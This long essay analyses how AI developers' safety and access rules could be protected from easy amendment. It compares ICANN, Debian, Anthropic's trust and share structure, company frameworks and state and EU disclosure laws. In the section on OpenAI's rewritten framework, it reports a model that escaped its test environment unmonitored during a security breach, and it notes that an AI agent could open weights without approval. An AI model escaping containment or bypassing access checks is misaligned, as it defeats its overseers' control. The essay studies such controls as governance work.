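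The panels that review ICANN's decisions can be slow to rule. In June 2019 ICANN removed the limits on what the operator of .org could charge. In December 2022, more than three years later, a panel ruled that ICANN had made the decision without the openness its bylaws require. The bylaws also call for a standing panel of at least seven members, but for years ICANN did not appoint one, so the parties had to find panellists for each case.

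ICANN first used the amendment procedure in 2017, on a minor matter. The board wanted to move the handling of people's requests to reconsider ICANN decisions from one of its committees to a new one. Even this needed the community's approval, as Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* explains.

Before ICANN gave away money from its auctions of domain endings, a working group recommended barring unsuccessful grant applicants from using reconsideration or independent review. ICANN's Fundamental Bylaws gave them that right, so removing it would normally have required an amendment. The board first planned to have applicants waive the right in the programme's terms and conditions, but critics objected that a contract clause would bypass the community. The board then proposed a narrow amendment instead, which it approved on 10 November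 2024. ICANN Empowered Community's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2025) certified the groups' approval on 9 January.

The waiver would have narrowed the reviewer's remit without changing the text, which is one way a chief executive could get around the example policy. People noticed it because ICANN has to publish its terms and because several of the groups employ staff who follow its decisions closely. No outside groups follow a company's internal policy in this way.

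Having five groups review a change doesn't guarantee that all of them will examine it carefully. On 3 May 2026 ICANN's board approved changes to the bodies that oversee ICANN's management of the domain name registry (ICANN, 2026). The address registries supported the changes after finding no effect on their own operations, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). That is a sensible use of limited time, but a group that checks only for effects on itself adds little protection to rules that mainly affect others. The groups had approved the changes by 3 July, according to ICANN Empowered Community's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026).

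The community did not face a board determined to win on any of these amendments. The groups also have their own interests. Many of the businesses among them hold contracts with ICANN, so they could agree with the board on something that hurts internet users.

An access policy could copy ICANN by treating silence as consent to some changes. Changes to the staff list in rule C could take effect a week after the committee notifies the separate panel, unless two panel members object. Changes to the two-person check in rule B would still need the panel's active approval. The panel could then oversee routine changes without voting on each one.

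### Debian: three to one

About a thousand volunteer developers maintain Debian, a free operating system. They elect a leader but can also settle questions themselves by general vote. Debian's constitution requires a two-to-one majority to override the project's Technical Committee and a three-to-one majority to amend the constitution itself.

Debian's constitution gives the same protection to two other documents, which it calls Foundation Documents. The Social Contract sets out the project's promises to users, and the Free Software Guidelines define which software counts as free. Because the constitution itself lists these documents, removing one from the list also takes a three-to-one majority. This prevents members from removing a document's protection by simple majority and then amending it the same way.

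This protection grew out of a dispute in 2000, when some developers wanted Debian to stop distributing software that did not meet its guidelines, which would have meant changing the Social Contract. The constitution allowed developers to "issue" policy documents but did not mention changing or withdrawing them, so it was unclear what majority the change needed. *Constitutional, Parliamentary Issues*, a mailing-list message from July of that year, proposed new wording for the clause. A later proposal, Debian's *Superseded*, would have required a three-to-one majority for any document "critical to the core of the project". On the mailing list, John (2000) objected in *PROPOSED* that requiring 75% agreement was unreasonably high. Debian did not settle the question until 2003, when its *Constitutional Amendment* gave developers an express power to replace and withdraw such documents and required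 a three-to-one majority for the most important ones.

Developers rank the options on a ballot, including a default option that leaves things as they are. Let *V*(*A*, *D*) be the number of voters who rank change *A* above the default *D*. Under the older wording, as Debian set it out in a proposal of 2015, a change that needed three to one passed only if

*V*(*A*, *D*) > 3 × *V*(*D*, *A*).

A vote of 225 to 75 would fail because 225 is exactly three times 75. The proposal was to let an exact three-to-one vote pass.

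People who don't vote don't count towards this ratio. A quorum rule sets a low minimum for general votes, where the number of developers supporting the change must be at least 1.5 times the square root of the total, or 48 people if there are 1,000. The ratio is therefore hard to meet only if enough opponents vote. A constitution that requires two thirds of all members of parliament avoids this problem, but a volunteer project might never reach such a majority because so many of its members are inactive.

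The first serious trouble came in 2004, when the required majority of developers passed a proposal titled "Editorial amendments to the Social Contract". It replaced a promise that Debian would remain entirely free software with a promise that the system "and all its components" would be free. The new wording clearly covered manuals and firmware (the code that devices such as wireless cards need to run), which some developers had thought were exempt because they did not count as software.

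The release manager concluded that he could no longer publish the next version as planned, because it contained manuals and firmware that did not meet the guidelines. This surprised many voters, who had thought the change was meant to tidy the language. A second vote that summer postponed the new wording until after the release, which came out in June 2005.

The supermajority requirement did not prevent this mistake, because most voters relied on the same description of the proposal, which was misleading, intentionally or not. The requirement then made the mistake harder to correct, since the second vote also needed a three-to-one majority. The release manager understood the consequences best, but he worked them out after the vote. Before voting on a change, an access committee could ask the administrators what they would do differently the day after it passed, and put their answer on the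 ballot.

A three-to-one rule also needs somebody to decide when it applies. At Debian this is the project secretary, who runs the votes and settles disputes about the constitution. In 2008 developers voted on whether to release another version that still contained problematic firmware. The secretary, who alone had the power to classify proposals, decided that some of the options would in effect override the Social Contract and so needed a three-to-one majority. Their supporters disagreed, and also complained about how he had put the ballot together. He had little protection against the anger his decision provoked, and he resigned that December.

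Debian voted on firmware again in 2022. Many laptops could no longer connect to a network during installation without non-free firmware, so the official installer was of little use on them. Some options on the ballot would have added the firmware to the installer without amending the Social Contract, and these needed only an ordinary majority. Others also amended the Social Contract to permit the change. One of these won, and it added a sentence saying that official installation media may include such firmware.

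Debian's developers voted to change the promise openly, although it would have been easier to argue that the old text already permitted what they wanted. That argument would have been much less bold than the decision of Honduras's constitutional chamber to declare a presidential term limit inapplicable. In Debian's case, it probably helped that the issue was familiar after nearly twenty years of argument and that nobody stood to gain much personal power from the result.

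Debian's constitution expressly leaves developers free to refuse work, so no one can make them carry out a decision. Companies and charities hold the project's money and trademarks on its behalf, and a dispute over those could go to court, but the Social Contract has effect mostly because the people who maintain the software archive follow it. If they stopped, the other developers could replace them, or could copy all the software and start again under another name, as some did after a dispute over a core component in 2014. An AI developer cannot rely on copying as a safeguard, because rule B is meant to prevent dissatisfied staff from leaving with a copy of the weights.

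### Anthropic: a trust that elects the board

Anthropic protects a power to appoint directors. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. These directors may put safety ahead of profit, but in most cases only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 the company announced a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company run the trust, which holds a special class of shares, Class T. Anthropic expected the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years.

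*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the design of the trust, which they worked on as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, trustees have elected their successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask the company for information, but it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

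These arrangements meet some of the conditions for an independent panel. The trustees hold no shares in the company, and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. Their one-year terms are short compared with the tenure that *The Federalist* recommended for judges, but the other trustees, not the company, decide whether to renew them. Turnover has been high, however, so the trustees as a body lose experience that the executives keep. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in October 2026, and only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was among the five who started in 2023. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January 2026, was not on the list either.

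### The amendment routes of 2023

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a change that would materially alter the trust or its rights:

| Who agrees to the change | When it is available | Can the trustees block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees and the shareholders | Always | Yes |
| The trustees and the directors | Until the trust can elect a majority of the board | Yes |
| A supermajority of the shareholders | Always, but the threshold rises over time | No |

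The second route is no longer available once the trust elects most of the directors. This is sensible, because the trustees and the directors they chose could otherwise change the trust on their own.

The third route is the important one because it lets shareholders change or abolish the trust against the trustees' wishes. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and defended it openly. The company wanted the trust to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but the arrangement was new and it thought the first design was unlikely to be right. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power and the company gained experience with it. This resembles the six-month trial that the example policy suggests for new rules.

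Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives the percentages from an earlier version of the charter, though they come from an automated check of the text. Before November 2024, one of two alternative routes required 75% of the voting power. The general shareholder threshold then rose to 85%, and the 75% figure applied only to the founders' voting shares. On these figures, shareholders with just over 15% of the votes could protect the trust.

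That is a high threshold, but its strength depends on how many separate interests the shareholders have. If the founders and a few large investors agree that the trust is a nuisance, they may reach 85% fairly easily. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* centred its criticism on this, arguing that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked, and that outsiders could not judge whether it could while the details remained secret.

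The criticism was fair as a complaint about evidence, but it is less convincing as a claim that the trust has no power. Abolishing the trust takes organisation and would attract a lot of attention, and until then the trustees can elect and remove directors. Similarly, a large enough majority could abolish a constitutional court, but the court keeps its powers until that happens.

### The filing of October 2026

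In September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven co-founders voting control in most corporate matters. On 26 October the company published the details when it applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for five classes:

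| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes directors for a majority of the board's seats |
| F | The co-founders' joint company, with one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only "certain limited matters" |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
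| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Class T is not a share of the general vote, so it can't be added to the founders' 50.1%. The trust decides most board elections, and the founders decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on.

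The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg puts their combined stake at about a tenth, and they have pledged to give away 80% of it. They would then own about 2% but still hold 50.1% of the vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot cast this vote alone, because a majority of the founders has to agree. If they cannot, the 50.1% is divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The founders lose this voting share once the joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

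After that, the trust would have more influence over board elections than any other single party. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so shareholders would need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The charter, or certificate of incorporation, creates the Class T share and gives its holder the right to elect directors. The trust agreement governs the trust itself, including how trustees are chosen, what their duties are, and how the trust can be changed or ended.

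In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written on 7 October 2026, shortly before the filing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the charter then in force that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

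*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 of Anthropic's October filing. Their inclusion meets the critics' most basic request, more than three years after the company announced the trust.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Overruling it therefore seems to require the employees' votes as well as the founders'. When the plan first became known, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employee shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

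This changes who can use the failsafe. In 2023 it belonged to the shareholders in general, who were meant to use it if the trustees damaged the company. With Class F in place, the other shareholders together have 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not reach any supermajority without the founders, who hold the rest. If the old 85% threshold applied to votes counted this way, the founders would need about 70% of the other shareholders' votes.

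The founders can now stop investors from abolishing the trust, which investors might want to do if it delayed a profitable model. But two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, and the trust is supposed to oversee the board that supervises them. Much of the trust's protection therefore depends on whether employees are willing to refuse.

Employees have some advantages as a veto player. There are thousands of them, many joined because of the company's stated purpose, and they would probably hear about a plan to abolish the trust. But they also work for the people who would ask for their votes, and most own shares whose value a restrictive trust could reduce. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. This prevents rivals from gaining a say, but it also takes the vote away from employees who leave for another developer in protest.

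### An empty seat

The trust's control of the board has already proved less secure than the share classes suggest. According to loops, in early October 2026 the trust chose the directors for four of the board's seven seats, but one of those directors had resigned in May and the trust had not yet replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

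For at least four months, the trust was entitled to a majority on the board but did not have one in practice. The trustees could have ended this at any time by appointing someone, and nothing suggests that the other directors took advantage of it. But it came about without anyone having to amend a rule, capture a reviewer or win a vote. The October filing allows it to happen again, because it gives the trust a majority of the board's *authorised* seats, which may not be a majority of the directors in office.

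The gap would matter just as much in the example policy. If the panel has three seats and one is empty, a decision that requires two votes must be unanimous, which makes rule B harder to weaken. But if the reviewer needs two votes to cancel a change, a vacancy makes cancellation harder, which helps the chief executive. The developer should name deputies in advance and deny the chief executive any casting vote on protected rules.

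### What the trust can see and do

Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. As Popular AI notes, the filing gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true because the trust influences decisions by choosing the directors who oversee them. The trustees do not approve individual access rules or the company's safety framework, so an executive could weaken the two-person check without a vote by the trustees.

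One provision does come close to access policy. The charter that loops read requires Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice would warn the trustees if executives tried to escape the company's rules by moving a model to another company, but the trust has only a right to be told. Trustees who objected would have to persuade their directors to stop the transfer or replace them with directors who would, and the notice would have to arrive early enough for that.

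Enforcement is also uneven. The trust is a shareholder, so it can go to court if the company refuses to seat its directors. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough. This helps if trustees neglect their duties, but less so if the trustees, the founders and the main shareholders are all content. The public would benefit from the trust but cannot enforce it, because the trust has a purpose rather than beneficiaries who could sue.

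Going public may slightly increase the number of people who can hold the directors to account. Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, but normally only if they own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL mentions. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. But courts give directors wide discretion in such cases, and a suit over the balance of interests would be a clumsy way to defend one access rule.

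Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 the trustees included a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist who advises the government. They are well placed to judge whether a board is doing its job, but to judge whether a change to a software setting had weakened the two-person check, they would need technical staff who do not report to Anthropic's executives.

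The company can fairly reply that it has given away more control than the law required, that it called the trust an experiment from the start, and that it has now published the agreement. It also gave the trustees the closing commentary in a public benefit report that it plans to publish every year (Anthropic, 2026). But as far as outsiders know, the trustees have never forced the founders to do something they opposed. In contrast, ICANN's panels have ruled against ICANN, and Debian's developers have had to follow a rule that delayed their own release. The trust's strength will remain uncertain until it wins a comparable dispute, however well the documents are drafted.

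## How AI developers' safety and access rules are changed now

Anthropic's trustees help choose the people who run the company, but they don't vote on its rules for handling models. Those rules are in a safety framework, a document in which a developer describes the dangers it tests for, the safeguards it plans to use and who makes the decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists a protocol for updating the policy among their usual elements. Such protocols are the closest thing most developers have to an amendment clause. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are each a paragraph long, and neither treats access rules differently from the other rules.

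### Who can change the frameworks

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

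| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal safety group, any of five department heads, or the executive leadership |
| Who approves it | The board | The text names nobody |
| Who else takes part | The trust, which the board consults | The legal department, which runs the process, and two boards that see material changes "for oversight" |
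| What the company publishes | The new text by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes | Material changes and the reasons for them, up to 30 days after the update |

Anthropic's procedure is better than rule D in the example policy because a body above the chief executive has to agree. But the chief executive and one employee control which changes the board considers, so directors who want a stricter policy may have to wait for those two to propose it. The result of the board's vote also depends on which seats are filled. While one of the trust's seats was empty, the directors elected by shareholders could apparently have used the chief executive's casting vote to change the policy even if every director chosen by the trust opposed the change.

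The trust has more power over some of Anthropic's Risk Reports than over the rule that gives it that power. These published reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead with them. The chief executive and the officer normally approve them, but if a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors create much of the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this extra safeguard. However, the board only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy, so it could remove the trust's right to approve such reports and then approve the next one without it. Double entrenchment is meant to prevent this kind of two-step change.

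The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives complaints about breaches. In Hart's terms, one employee shares the power to propose new rules and has much of the power to settle disputes about existing ones. Anthropic limits this power in two ways. Complaints about the officer must also have a route to a board member, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good.

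OpenAI's procedure for changing its Preparedness Framework is looser. The framework's "Update and approval process" section doesn't specify who must approve an update. The company's leadership can accept or reject the safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. That power is important, but it applies to releases, not to the text of the framework.

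Google DeepMind has published less than either of the other two developers about how it changes its rules. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said it expected the document to evolve and would publish substantive revisions, but it did not set out a procedure for approving them. That version recommends security levels for model weights and covers some large-scale internal uses of models.

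### What the frameworks say about internal access

OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. Staff who use a model's parameters through an interface need authorisation, and the company regularly reviews the controls on that access. These measures resemble rules A and B. But the company presents them as examples, doesn't say how many people must approve access, and gives no procedure for dropping a measure. If administrators switched off the second approval, the legal department would have much influence over whether the framework needed an update.

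Anthropic describes most of its current safeguards in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It promises to keep its practice in line with each report or disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Suppose it weakened an access control the day after one report's coverage period ended. That report might appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so the public might not learn of the change for about seven months. Staff would probably know sooner, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports and can raise concerns.

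Under Anthropic's policy, once AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, a developer should show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop employees from getting round it, "up to and including the company’s CEO".

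Few public documents from a developer address the concern behind rule B this closely. But the passage is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. It also covers only *circumventing* the usage policy. A chief executive who could not get past the controls might still be able to rewrite the policy, and the recommendation doesn't say who should have that power.

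### Three recent changes

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. The biggest change came with version 3.0 in February. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards to the second list. The company reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

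On paper, no one person could reverse version 3.4, because a reversal would need a proposal from two people and the board's approval. But the policy has only one procedure for all changes, so dropping its central promise took the same steps as correcting a detail. A constitution with tiered amendment rules would have required more to drop the promise. Changes made through the single procedure have also strengthened the policy. In April, version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The board could remove these rights through the same procedure.

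On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says OpenAI was concerned because one of its models had been involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and because there was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

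*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped from its test environment in the breach, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The company then required a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The system checks every token, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

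OpenAI's new rule took effect before its new framework existed. The company was still applying the old framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. On 18 November, it described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

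OpenAI could tighten its rules within weeks because it didn't have to follow a slow procedure, but the same freedom would let it loosen them. As far as the published documents show, the leadership could drop the monitoring requirement without anyone else's consent, although a board committee would have oversight. The 20% cost gives the leadership a continuing reason to drop the requirement.

A reorganisation can also change who has a say in the rules without amending them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that both sides agree separate senior staff are responsible for areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and that OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. The Frontier Governance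 Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes. Leaving such a post empty would remove one route for proposals without changing the text.

**Anthropic's 14-day wait.** The third change is a true access rule. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards preventing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

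In the example policy, this would change rule C to take the capabilities teams off the access list for two weeks. For that to work, someone would have to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", when its training has ended, and whether a project that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capabilities research. Amodei's announcement doesn't say who would decide.

The chief executive can probably reverse this change alone. He announced it in an essay on his personal website and called it an experiment. The wait isn't in the scaling policy, whose version 3.4 predates it by nearly five months, and nothing published so far requires a board vote to end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

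Until then, the main protection is that going back on it would be embarrassing, which may deter the company somewhat. Amodei says that many employees joined because of particular responsible practices, and they might object if the company quietly abandoned one. But they would have to find out first, and the company has not promised to publish a record of when each wait began and ended. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would be well placed to check.

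Critics disagree about how much the wait achieves. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that we are six model generations away from an AI that nobody can stop, so waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days in total, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, but also sees value in practising the technique. For access rules, the practice may matter more than the delay, because a company that has never kept its own researchers away from a finished model doesn't know whether its controls can do it.

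### Laws that require disclosure

The companies' procedures operate alongside two state statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the European Commission can impose fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |
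| Regular review | Every year | Every year | At least every 12 months |
| After a change | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

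SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain in their frameworks, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification by insiders as well as outsiders, how they manage risks from internal use, and when they will update the framework. California's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer these duties cover.

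None of the three lets anyone veto a change to a framework. Suppose a developer's published framework includes rule B. If an executive opens the weights with only one approval, the company has broken its framework and may have to pay a fine. If the company first repeals rule B and publishes a justification, the same access is not a breach. SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be good.

The timing is also a problem. South Africa's 30-day notice comes before parliament considers an amendment, whereas California lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it. This makes little difference for most promises, but if a developer repealed rule B, the weights could be gone by the time anyone outside the company learned of it.

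Developers can also choose which document contains a promise. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that California's law requires, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise says that where legal requirements differ from its scaling policy, it handles them in separate documents. So it seems a company could weaken a promise in its voluntary policy without having to justify the change under the law, as long as the legal document never contained that promise. A developer that wants the law's modest protection for an access rule should put the rule in the document the law covers.

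Disclosure still helps, because staff, journalists and legislators can check a required justification against later events. The EU's AI Office can also see material that the public cannot. If it found a serious risk, the Commission could restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. But this is a power to block a product, so it wouldn't directly stop a company from changing who may use a model internally.

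New York came closer to creating such a power. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's.

Congress could override both state laws. Lotz reports that Washington was still debating such an override at the end of November 2026. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and would allow an override only for the specific matters the federal law covers. The dispute resembles the earlier problem of rule E, because a higher authority can undo the rule. A weak federal law that replaced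 the state laws would remove the duty to justify changes without any developer having to amend anything.

### Putting a rule beyond the company's reach

Amodei's essay also makes the most concrete recent proposal for taking a rule on how models are used out of a developer's control. He wants Congress to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland estimates that the proposal would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

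Even an ordinary statute is entrenched from a company's point of view, because the company cannot repeal it. Congress can do so by a simple majority, but a chief executive can only try to influence the vote. Under the proposal, the agency could extend the wait if models became more dangerous, but nothing in Amodei's description lets it set the wait below the statutory minimum. The wait applies to every team doing this kind of research, so extending it would not give any one group in the company sole use of the model.

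He would also let the government block training runs and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A reviewer of access rules would face the same difficulty to a lesser degree, because it is much easier to establish whether two independent people approved access than whether a model is too dangerous to train.

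Other proposals would entrench rules inside the company or spread access beyond it. Anthropic's recommended usage policy would bind the chief executive, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that several independent parties share access to the strongest capabilities. Both proposals need a rule for how they can be changed, but neither supplies one, so a developer could adopt either and soon drop it with an ordinary management decision.

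### Do fixed rules go out of date too quickly?

Developers have a serious reason to keep their rules flexible. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It used to sort safeguards into numbered safety levels, but it now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe. OpenAI also had a framework, but still failed to monitor the model that escaped. If either company had required a supermajority to change its 2023 rules, it might still be carefully following procedures designed for the wrong dangers.

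The revision dates support part of this objection. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026, an average of 34 days apart. The upper-tier procedure suggested for the example policy requires two votes at least 30 days apart, so the company would have spent most of that period waiting for its next vote. Entrenching the whole framework would therefore be unworkable.

Tests, capability thresholds and technical safeguards go out of date fastest. Requirements to log who uses the strongest model and to have two independent people approve any copying of the weights do not depend on which test best measures the model's ability to design a virus. A developer can therefore entrench only these requirements and leave the tests in the lower tier, where rules are easier to change.

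Even simple access rules can become too narrow. Rule B requires two people to approve access, but a company might configure its system to apply the check only to people's accounts. An AI agent working for the company could then open the weights without anyone's approval. Anthropic's planned logs would cover AI systems as well as human insiders, which suggests that the company has seen this problem. The committee and the panel could fix it by extending the rule, and the example policy's fast route for new restrictions would cover the time until they did.

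Competition makes the objection harder to answer. Amodei has not adopted the 60-to-90-day wait voluntarily, and Häggström criticises him for making it depend on what competitors do. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy also depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risks. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A conditional rule like this can adapt without an amendment, but here Anthropic itself judges whether the condition still holds. If an outside reviewer made that judgment instead, the rule would be both flexible and difficult to evade.

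The argument from competition also applies much more to pauses than to controls on access. A 90-day wait delays some of a developer's research by 90 days, while requiring a second approval before anyone copies the weights may take only a few minutes each time. Anthropic expects to log its critical development work comprehensively whatever other companies do. Monitoring can take substantial resources, as with OpenAI's 20%, so a developer might reasonably keep the method of monitoring easy to change while entrenching the requirement that someone outside the executives' control can see who used the model.
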